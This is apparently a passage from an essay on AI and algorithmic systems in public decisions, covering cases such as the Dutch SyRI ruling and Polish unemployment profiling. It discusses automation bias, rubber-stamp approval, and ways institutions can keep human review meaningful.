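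**People decide in advance how much each value counts, and the machine applies those weights consistently to each decision.** The American lung allocation rules come close to this, because a score ranks patients using weights that people approved beforehand. This arrangement fails when the weights are wrong or nobody foresaw a case, because the machine repeats the error until somebody notices.

It also fails when outsiders can't see the rule, because they can't point out what is wrong with it. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link records from several agencies and look for welfare fraud. Its risk indicators and models were secret. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to privacy. In the separate childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. De Fine Licht and Folland describe similar flaws there,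 including opaque models and a lack of appeals.

When an AI system recommends and a person approves, the person officially makes the value judgement, but the model's training or the wording of the request may already have settled much of it. If hundreds of town councils relied on the same model, the model's preferences could influence every council, even though none had chosen them. Fulay and colleagues warn that AI trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models.

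Human approval risks becoming a formality. Until 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Officials changed the program's category in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review of studies of decision software in medicine, found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely.

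The Polish figure doesn't prove that officials failed to think, since they may have agreed with the program. The hiring managers and judges in the studies of discretion had the opposite fault, overruling good advice too often. The result depends on which recommendations people overrule. Suppose a program makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. An official who overrules 50 of them accepts 95%, whichever 50 he picks. If all 50 are among the program's errors, 50 wrong decisions remain. If he picks the 50 at random, he will on average correct 5 errors and create 45 new ones, leaving 140.

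Several governments already use AI systems in decisions about individuals. De Fine Licht and Folland mention employment agencies that assess how employable people are, social services that assess whether children are at risk, and police forces that predict where crime will occur. None of these uses weighs jobs against carbon emissions, so they are better evidence of how officials treat advice than of how well machines weigh values.

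Institutions can make careless approval less likely. The article in The National suggests rotating staff between roles, rewarding them for questioning recommendations and requiring active confirmation at important points. Fourie and colleagues add that policymakers should remain able to do the work without the model. The factory's board could also write down its own preference before seeing the model's recommendation, so that it at least notices when the two differ.

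A board could also test its own attention by having someone occasionally slip in a recommendation that contradicts its stated values, such as choosing Retrofit over Keep at a carbon price of €300 a tonne. If the directors approve it, they have stopped checking, and the workers can't rely on them to catch a real mistake.
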